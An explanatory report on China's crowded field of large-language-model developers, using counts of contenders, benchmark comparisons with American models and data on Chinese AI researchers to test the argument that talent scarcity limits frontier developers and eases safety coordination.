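# China's Crowded Field of AI Developers as a Test of the Talent-Scarcity Argument

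## What is the "battle of a hundred models", and what does it test?

The "battle of a hundred models" (百模大战, also translated as "hundred model war") is the Chinese press's name for the rush by Chinese organisations to launch large language models from 2023 on. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Within a year, Chinese search companies, online retailers, telecoms manufacturers and start-ups had announced well over a hundred models.

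The rush bears on the talent-scarcity argument, which holds that there are so few top AI researchers that only a handful of developers can build the most capable models. It also holds that a few developers will race less hard and agree on safety more easily than many would. China is an obvious place to check the argument because it has a large supply of researchers and many developers.

### Where the phrase comes from

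Chinese AI entrepreneurs were using the phrase by March 2023. *Hundred Model War*, Colville's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, traces one of its earliest appearances to a podcast that month. An unnamed entrepreneur on the podcast said that China needed its own big model and that ruthless competition would probably leave only a few strong ones. The Chinese phrase differs by one character from 百团大战, the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a 1940 campaign against the Japanese army celebrated in Communist Party history. State media and the industry both adopted the phrase enthusiastically. In September 2023, Tencent's vice president Jiang Jie said, "A war of a hundred models has begun," TechCentral reported.

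ChatGPT set off the rush, but the State Council, China's cabinet, had already published a plan in 2017 to draw level with the world's best in AI by 2020. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes dual shocks from the United States: in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later ChatGPT appeared. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened at home. By September 2023 start-ups and large companies were announcing products "on an almost daily basis", according to The Japan Times.

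Many of the launches had little substance. 林 (2023), in *Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, mocked developers for building models in PowerPoint and complained that the products were alike and had got no further than the launch event. In July 2024 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the battle had "caused a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". Li had an interest in saying so, since an established company like Baidu would benefit from fewer competitors, but his complaint matches what reporters had seen a year earlier.

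### How a large model comes about

Developers build a large model in two stages. Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power, or compute. In this stage, the model processes very large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers measure text in tokens, small units that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and bill customers by the token. Training and using a model both require compute, most of which comes from specialised chips.

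Tencent reported that its first Hunyuan model, from 2023, had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token if every parameter is used in every step. Hunyuan's pre-training would therefore have taken roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which requires a great many chips however talented the team is.

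A developer can skip pre-training, the most expensive stage, by building on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many Chinese laboratories began this way with Llama, a model from the American company Meta. An announced model is therefore poor evidence that its maker could pre-train one. The talent-scarcity argument concerns contenders, which are developers that train their own large models from scratch and keep them near the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given time.

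### The main developers

Four of the best-known developers are large internet companies. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, makes the Ernie models. Fortune (2023) reported several unflattering comparisons between Baidu's first chatbot and ChatGPT. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen, a family of open-weight models with users around the world. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan.

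The others are younger and smaller. Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). Its R1 model of early 2025 alarmed investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. Liang first took outside money in 2026, on terms that kept him in control, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

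Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, also dates from early 2023. Its co-founder Yang Zhilin had taught at Tsinghua University and worked at Google and Meta, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). In autumn 2026, investors valued the company at about $50 billion, and Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) reported that it planned to list in Hong Kong.

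Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of a Tsinghua research group in 2019. Yan Junjie, formerly of the computer-vision company SenseTime, co-founded MiniMax in 2021, and Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. Besides these nine, the field includes companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, both of which KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* lists among the early entrants.

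### The talent-scarcity argument

The argument has four steps, each resting on the one before:

1. Top researchers are few.
2. So few developers can reach the frontier.
3. So competition is milder, because a developer with few rivals loses less by taking extra time over safety.
4. So safety and coordination are easier. Coordination here means that developers or governments keep to shared limits, standards or disclosures which each might otherwise break for advantage.

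People tend to hold one or two of these claims, and some who accept one dispute the next.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made remarks both for and against the claim that top researchers are scarce. Ma (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* that Altman thinks companies are betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to make the breakthroughs to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. But Altman also guessed that "many thousands of people" could make such discoveries. Both remarks can be true if ability is fairly common and a proven record is rare. In that case, the scarce resource is experience, which spreads as laboratories train people who later leave.

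The talent-scarcity argument moves from few researchers to few developers, and there are at least rough counts of the developers. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. By November 2026, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Neither remark establishes what determines the number. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, observes that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers are becoming concentrated in the same few companies, and that training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars. A lack of researchers, chips or money could therefore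 be what keeps other developers out. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient, and if that is right, a country could double its number of researchers without gaining another frontier developer.

It is more doubtful that having fewer developers makes competition milder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It concludes that a merger would reduce racing, in which developers cut time or care on safety for fear that a rival will get there first, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still race one another, and regulation might have reduced racing between separate projects anyway. Going from ten developers to five should have an even smaller effect. Competition among the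 few American developers does not look mild. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in "an outright race" for market share and investors' cash. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Scarcity can even intensify the rivalry, because the few companies compete for the same researchers. Altman called the market for researchers the most intense of his career.

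Coordination should be easier among a small number of developers, if only because there are fewer parties to persuade and monitor. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks joint safety testing and shared information among leading laboratories could reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that American antitrust law may deter them. A small field still faces that obstacle, since competition authorities worry about agreements among the few firms that dominate a market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei sets out one step for companies in democratic countries and another for dealings with authoritarian governments, where he sees compliance as hard to verify. On that view, who the parties are matters at least as much as how many there are.

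Amodei also disputes the premise that rivalry is bad for safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He is a chief executive describing his own firm's good influence, so his account deserves some skepticism. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it poses a problem for the argument. It works only if several employers want the same person and that person is hard to replace. Scarce researchers would then improve safety through their bargaining power, whether or not the field is small.

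Some would not want a small field even where it does make agreement easier. Konwinski considers the concentration of talent and compute dangerous in itself, and Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

### The prediction for China

The talent-scarcity argument, reversed, implies that a country with many researchers will have more contenders, fiercer competition and harder coordination. The reversal also assumes that researchers run out before compute does. If a contender needs at least *t* top researchers and *c* units of compute, and a country has *T* researchers and *C* units of compute, the number of contenders can't exceed the smaller of *T/t* and *C/c*. In a hypothetical country with 2,000 researchers, 200 needed per contender and enough chips for four contenders, the limit is four, and another 2,000 researchers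 wouldn't raise it.

| Step | Forecast for a country with many researchers | What would count against the step |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers are few | The country is an exception, with a deep pool | People with no record at leading laboratories repeatedly build models near the frontier |
| Few researchers, so few developers | Many contenders | A deep pool beside few contenders, or contenders that quit for want of chips or money while they still have their researchers |
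| Few developers, so milder competition | Price cuts, poaching and hurried releases grow with the number of contenders | A handful that race as hard as a crowd, or rivalry that stays as fierce after the field thins |
| Milder competition, so easier safety and coordination | Less care over safety, and fewer shared commitments that hold | A crowded field that keeps common standards, or a small one that cannot agree on any |

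A "top" researcher here means someone good enough to help staff a contender. The term needs a definition before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, a defender of the argument who is shown evidence of a large pool of capable Chinese researchers can always reply that the truly exceptional ones are rarer, which would make the scarcity claim impossible to refute.

### Why one country is a weak test

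China and the United States differ in many ways besides talent, and these differences do not all affect the number of developers in the same direction. China's shortage of chips should reduce the number of Chinese contenders. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, named energy, talent and compute as the critical resources and said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". The emergence of many developers despite a chip shortage is better evidence for the power of talent than it would be if chips were plentiful.

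Public money should increase the number of AI developers, whatever the supply of researchers. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, counts more than thirty provincial governments backing rival AI champions, although he credits market forces as much as state direction for China's rise in AI. Private capital is harder to separate from state capital than it looks. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that both state-backed institutions and technology companies invested in DeepSeek's October 2026 round, and 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) puts the state investors' share at about 27 per cent, up from 2 per cent in the previous round.

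Chinese developers also followed OpenAI, so they could imitate a product that had already been shown to work. Some could also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both reduce the number of top researchers a newcomer needs. Some of the competitive pressure in China may come from abroad, since Moonshot measured its Kimi K3 model against the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. That pressure would remain if half the domestic developers disappeared.

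Comparing national totals cannot isolate the effect of talent because too much else varies at once. It is easier to check each step of the argument separately, by looking at who staffs the contenders, why others gave up, and whether developers behaved differently as the field grew. If a crowded Chinese field kept to shared safety commitments, that would count against the last step, whatever had caused the crowding.

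## How many Chinese developers are serious contenders?

Published counts range from three to several thousand, depending on what they cover. The Chinese regulator has received more than 6,000 filings, tallies of Chinese models range from about 100 to 1,509, and one recruiter thinks about a dozen companies can still afford heavy pre-training. The larger figures matter little to the talent-scarcity argument because they include many organisations that have never trained a large model from scratch.

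### Filings and models

Companies must file generative AI services in a model registry kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of the registry's records, up to November 2025. Some records cover models and others cover particular functions, such as generating video or a virtual livestream host, so a large company can appear many times. Alibaba, for example, has filed functions for business software, shopping and media, among other things.

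Even an organisation that files a record of a model may not have built it. Qian's figures for newly developed models combine those that organisations trained from scratch with those they fine-tuned, which means training someone else's open-weight model a little further for a particular use. Other records cover services that run an existing model unchanged. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants and state-controlled banks seven customer-service assistants. Filers also include Tesla, the Chinese education company TAL and Tongji University's college of civil engineering, whose model is called CivilGPT. Many local governments pay a reward for each filing, which is another reason not to treat the total as a count of developers.

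The registry undercounts the leading developers' work. A developer files a family of models once, and later versions almost never appear. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 alarmed investors around the world. The registry also excludes models for internal or military use and services that operate only abroad. Qian found that the leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all releasing updates in quick succession that year, so the drop in filings is not evidence that they were easing off.

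Counts of models are smaller but not much more informative. In September 2023 the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 Chinese large language models, according to The Japan Times. That was 40 per cent of the world total, compared with 50 per cent for the United States. CCID Consulting also counted about 130, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023), but it included models from universities and research institutes and went back to 2019. Only 64 of its models came out in the first seven months of 2023, so about half were older than the "battle of a hundred models".

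Chinese developers had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that published the figure during the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Yicai Global, 2025). Xinhua's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025) reports a worldwide total of 3,755. These totals count launches, so they don't fall when a developer gives up, and they rise when an existing developer launches another model. The Academy also counted more than 5,100 Chinese AI companies. At most three in ten of them can have released a large model, and fewer if any company released several.

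Far fewer companies can pay for pre-training. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent, whom the Chinese outlet Tech Planet called Allen, said in late 2026 that only about a dozen companies in China could sustain heavy investment in it. A recruiter is well placed to know who is still hiring pre-training staff, but this is one person's impression, reported second-hand.

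The narrowing of the field fits what analysts had expected. When China had 100 or more models, Pan, in *China's crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout*, quoted Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia, who predicted that fewer companies would be able to carry on because training a big model took thousands of graphics processors. Training has since come to require more computation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, puts the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 2025 at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about twelve times the rough figure for Tencent's first Hunyuan model of 2023. The American developer xAI used about 33 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max.

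Some analysts count fewer than a dozen serious contenders. Luong lists five top Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu) but marks the list as partial. DIGITIMES's *China's AI model race tightens into a three-way contest* gives the lowest count, three, and attributes the consolidation to rising requirements for compute, capital and specialised talent.

### The six tigers and the latecomers

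The drop in the number of contenders is easiest to follow among the start-ups that the press called China's "AI tigers". KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* lists the usual six: 01.AI, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu. By the end of 2025, several of them had stopped competing to build general-purpose models, according to Caixin (2025).

01.AI is the clearest case of a company that still offers AI products but is no longer a serious contender. It began with consumer services, but since early 2025 it has worked for business customers, and Qian found that it mainly uses DeepSeek's models to do so. It would still appear in a count of filings. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine in 2025.

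Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot kept competing, at a heavy financial loss. Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed their shares in Hong Kong, where MiniMax raised $619 million, according to Luong. StepFun is harder to classify because it still releases its own general-purpose models, including Step 3.5 Flash in early 2026, but they have received less attention than those of the other three.

Meanwhile, companies from other industries were entering the field. Meituan, a food delivery company, released its first large LongCat model in September 2025. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, released MiMo V2.5 Pro, which in April 2026 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index.

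Two tigers dropped out and two much richer companies entered, so the number of serious developers changed less than talk of a shakeout would suggest. Unlike the tigers, the newcomers have large existing businesses to pay for their compute, and they can keep losing money on AI for as long as their management wants to. That is a reason to doubt that the field will shrink to three or four developers.

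The lead among Chinese developers also changes hands quickly. Artificial Analysis published these scores at three points in 2026:

| Month | Leading Chinese open-weight model | Next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 each | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 52 |
| June | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, 51 | MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 each; Kimi K2.6, 43 |
| October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 (weights not yet released) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, 32 each |

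Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the company keeps revising its tests. Kimi K2.6's score, for example, fell from 54 to 43 between April and June, although the model had not gotten worse. The changes in rank are real, though. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reported that Zhipu took the lead in June with a model no larger than its predecessor, which had scored 11 points lower. A count of contenders should cover at least several months, since October's top three alone would have left out both Xiaomi and MiniMax.

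### How far behind the American models are they?

A contender must also keep its models near the best available, which by late 2026 were American by a wide margin. On 6 December, 凤凰网 published the latest Intelligence Index scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

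Two months earlier, the gap had looked almost closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent on 9 October, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had found a gap of 6 per cent in June and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year. For comparison, an 18-point deficit on a leading score of 65 is about 28 per cent.

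The change over those two months comes partly from the tests, and Chinese models did not get worse. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, and the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60 per cent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the questions. The new version also includes harder tasks. On a set of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 63 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 per cent, while most of the open-weight models passed fewer than 10 per cent.

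Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which would have inflated their old scores. Or the old tests may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The results fit either explanation, and both imply that the 3 per cent figure understated the gap. Chinese models don't trail on every test, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests in the index.

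New American models account for the rest of the change. The top score on the index rose from 58 in late October to 65 in early December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's went from 46 to 47.

Users notice much less of a difference. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. In the first week of September 2026 the leader had 1,507 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3, in twelfth place, had 1,489, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated of two models is

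P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is the difference in rating. For a difference of 18 points, P is about 0.53. Voters would choose the world's leading model over Kimi K3 only 53 times in 100. Most everyday questions probably don't need the abilities that separate the two.

Measured in time, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier over that period was American. These estimates depend on the method used, because developers release models in jumps. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in December, and the best American models scored 48 in April and 53 in August. The lag is more than four months, because the Chinese model hasn't matched the August model, but less than eight, because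 it has beaten the April one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

A ranking of models makes the Chinese position look worse than a ranking of companies would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held essentially the whole top ten in December, often with several models each, so Moonshot in twelfth place had only a few companies ahead of it. The other Chinese developers were further behind. In October the best Chinese models with released weights scored 14 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a wider gap than the one between Kimi and the world leader. They also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36. On this index, China had one developer close to the frontier and a group some way behind it.

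### Weighting developers by size

A plain count treats a giant and a start-up as equals. Economists who want to allow for size often use the effective number of competitors:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each *s* is one company's share of the market. If ten companies have equal shares, N is 10. If one company has nearly everything, N is close to 1, however many others there are.

Suppose four companies in a hypothetical market have shares of 30, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, and five more have 5 per cent each. The squares of their shares add up to 0.175 (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 5 × 0.0025). One divided by 0.175 is about 5.7, so the market is as concentrated as one with between five and six companies of equal size.

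Very small companies hardly affect the effective number. Suppose that 100 newcomers enter this market and take 0.05 per cent each, and that the original nine shrink in proportion to make room. There are now 109 companies, but the effective number has risen only from 5.7 to 6.3. The hundreds of Chinese organisations that have released a model and found few users for it are in roughly the same position as these newcomers. If the pressure on a developer comes from rivals who could take a good part of its business, most of the hundred models in the "battle" never added much to that pressure.

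The result depends on what the shares measure. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway through which programmers send requests to many developers' models. In September 2026 DeepSeek's models handled 58 per cent of the tokens that passed through it but earned only 6.6 per cent of the spending. The square of 0.58 is 0.336, so the effective number of developers on the gateway by tokens cannot exceed three, however the others divide the remainder. By spending, DeepSeek is a minor supplier. Customers therefore paid, on average, about twenty times as much per token for other developers' models as for DeepSeek's.

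Token share measures how much people use a developer's models, while spending share measures how much money it earns towards the next round of training. A developer afraid of losing users has reason to watch DeepSeek closely, but one worried about revenue has more to fear from whoever collects the other 93 per cent of spending. Vercel's customers choose among American and Chinese models, so its figures describe competition on one international gateway, not market shares inside China.

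Market share is a poor test of whether a company is a contender, because a developer can build a model close to the frontier before it has many customers, as Xiaomi did, and a company with many customers can be running a model that someone else trained.

### A working figure

Six developers had a model among the best in China at some point between April and October 2026. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi placed near the top of the Artificial Analysis comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max ranked two places below Zhipu's model on Arena in September. A newer version ranked fourth on Arena for front-end programming, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps.

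ByteDance and Tencent belong with these six, though the evidence for them is somewhat different. ByteDance's main Doubao models are closed, so comparisons of open-weight models leave them out, but few companies can match its resources. KrASIA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance plans to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($23.4 billion) on AI-related procurement in 2026. Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, driven mainly by AI. A preview of its Hy4 model entered Arena's top 15 for front-end programming in September.

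That makes eight. Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and Meituan are borderline because each has trained its own large models, but the case that they have kept up with the first eight is weaker. Adding all four gives twelve, which matches the recruiter's estimate, though he may have had a different twelve in mind.

The definition of a serious contender is more open to doubt than the list of names. All eight developers qualify only if "near the best available" allows for a lag of several months and, since October, a large deficit on the hardest tests. A stricter standard could leave only Moonshot, and requiring a place among the world's top ten models would have left no Chinese contender in December 2026. The looser standard suits the talent-scarcity argument better, because developers a few months behind can still put pressure on one another, and any safety agreement would still have to include them.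 By that standard, China has about eight contenders, with the true number probably between six and twelve.

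## How deep is China's supply of AI researchers?

China probably has thousands of researchers good enough to work for a competitive AI developer, but far fewer people who have led the training of a large model. A new developer needs a hundred or more able researchers and a handful of people who know how to run weeks of computation without wasting it. Most of the evidence on Chinese talent comes from research papers, which are a much better guide to the number of able researchers than of experienced leaders.

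### Where leading researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo began counting the world's leading AI researchers with the 2019 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. It sampled researchers with accepted papers and traced where each had studied and worked, treating the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series. The latest edition, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the figures for 2019.

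| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those authors working in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 41% | 34% |

Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 28 per cent for China and 42 per cent for the United States, so the exact numbers for that year are uncertain, but the trend is the same either way.

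Few people from other countries do AI research in China, so China's share of all authors is close to the product of the first two columns. For 2025 this is 0.57 × 0.69, or 39 per cent. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the actual share as 40.6 per cent. Both factors have nearly doubled since 2019, so China's gain came about equally from producing more researchers and from keeping more of them. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the higher retention to jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, so a change of policy in Washington could reverse part of that increase.

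China still loses more researchers than it attracts. In the 2025 sample, its net loss was 1,729 people, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. Thirty authors had moved from China to the United States for every one who had moved the other way.

If the sample is representative, about 10,400 authors at the 2025 conference worked in China. The same calculation gives roughly 600 for 2019. Part of that growth came from the conference accepting about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Carnegie compares NeurIPS researchers to the Navy SEALs, but the group is not very exclusive, since it admits 25,000 people in a year. Many of these researchers work on subjects that have little to do with large language models.

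Many of these researchers are still students. The series counts doctoral students as working at their universities, which helps explain why universities rank so high. Peking University ranked first in 2025, as Google had in 2022, and *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua are now the top two workplaces for elite researchers. The students are part of the supply of laboratory staff because Chinese developers hire them before they graduate.

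City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites The Economist's figure that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China. It also cites the data company Digital Science, which found more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

### DeepSeek's authors

A conference count can't show who builds the models. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, started with one developer, DeepSeek. They listed everyone credited on its first five papers, released between January 2024 and early 2025, and looked each person up in OpenAlex, a public research catalogue that records the institutions researchers have belonged to and how often other papers cite their work.

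OpenAlex had affiliations for 201 of the 223 authors. Of those, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers in China, or 53.5 per cent, down from 55.2 per cent a year earlier. DeepSeek had taken on many new people without relying much more on researchers with foreign experience.

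The update leaves 85 authors without a known affiliation. The home-grown share of the full list would be 65 per cent if all of them had stayed in China and 41 per cent if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65 per cent. In the 2025 study, authors without affiliations had published very little, so they were probably junior staff with few chances to work abroad.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's model as the work of a team educated entirely in China. Eighty of the 356 authors have had an American affiliation, and they are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. In the 2025 data, the average and median citation counts for authors with American experience were both about twice those for the whole group.

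Foreign experience is also common among the 31 people named on every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team. In 2025, half of the 28 members with known affiliations had spent part of their careers abroad. By the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 had an entirely Chinese record. The other 21 may have studied or worked abroad, though some may have no affiliation on file.

The number of Key Team members with a purely Chinese record fell from 14 to ten, even though the team should consist of the same people in both counts. It had 31 members each time, and anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five. It is more likely that OpenAlex revised four members' profiles than that they took posts abroad during the year while still contributing to DeepSeek's papers.

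Some of those profiles look wrong. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel cell maker, which are unlikely employers for language model developers. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund in China before he launched DeepSeek, is listed as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, and OpenAlex has probably merged some of their profiles.

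Profiles that merge two people would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. They would also make the staff with American experience look more distinguished, because a merged profile has both people's citations and is more likely to include an American employer. In the other direction, someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would count as never having left China. The finding that about half of DeepSeek's authors are home-grown should hold despite these errors, but the gap in citations between those with and without American experience is less certain.

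### Are the other developers similar?

DeepSeek could be unusual. Liang says it hires for ability rather than experience, and its hedge-fund money meant it did not have to look impressive to outside investors. The evidence on other developers is less systematic, but it suggests they hire in much the same way.

A group of American and British writers visited most of the leading laboratories in spring 2026. *ChinAI Mood* (Interconnected, 2026), by one of the group, describes conversations with researchers at Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, among others. Many were doctoral students on internships of one or two years, with the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. Their average age was in the mid-twenties, and most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad. *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects), by another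 writer on the trip, also found that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors. Both accounts are impressions, and they are not independent, but they cover far more of the field than a study of one company can.

The laboratories told Interconnected that they did not see professors and industry veterans as a good source of researchers, because the field was too new for long experience in related subjects to help much. Professors lend students to companies because no university has enough chips to test the students' ideas. The students can still publish, often jointly with their universities, as Moonshot and Tsinghua have done. A developer in Beijing can therefore recruit people a year or two before they finish a doctorate. The same people would have to wait to join OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer internships, according to Interconnects.

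Job advertisements support the same conclusion. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 years at the American companies in the study. Campus recruitment accounted for nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' open engineering jobs.

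The gap is smaller among advertisements that state a number. In those, Chinese companies ask for 3.4 years of experience, while the American figure stays at 5.5. So nearly half of the headline gap comes from advertisements that give no figure. It is not entirely clear how the study handled these. According to one of its notes, they all count as zero years, but according to another, they are excluded unless they are for campus recruitment. A company that doesn't state a requirement may still hire someone experienced.

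Even the smaller gap doesn't measure the supply of talent directly. China's government presses universities to place their graduates through campus recruitment, and Wu and colleagues note that hiring aimed at new graduates might break the law in the United States. The study's data also come from a single day, 23 June 2026, and companies often approach their most senior recruits privately. The advertisements do show that six leading developers are willing to fill many technical jobs with people who have little experience, so they presumably find such recruits useful.

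Interconnects describes an extremely large supply of people in China suited to problems that someone else has already shown to be solvable. Some laboratory leaders on the trip doubted that China would soon produce many researchers who open up new fields, because that would require changes to education and incentives. A developer content to stay several months behind the Americans can manage with the first kind of researcher, but one that wants to lead may also need the second.

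### Who comes back from abroad

Zegart and Johnston's update reports that 70.3 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. They take this as a sign that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people who live in China, and it leaves out those who went to the United States and stayed.

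Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by tracking researchers who were already in America. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had taken a first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With a sample this small, the true share who returned could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent, which is still far below 70 per cent.

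The ten who returned have had a disproportionate influence. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities, where they can train others. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, leads Moonshot, which had China's highest-scoring model in December 2026. Moonshot's young researchers may come mostly from Chinese universities, but Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he turned down Apple to return to China.

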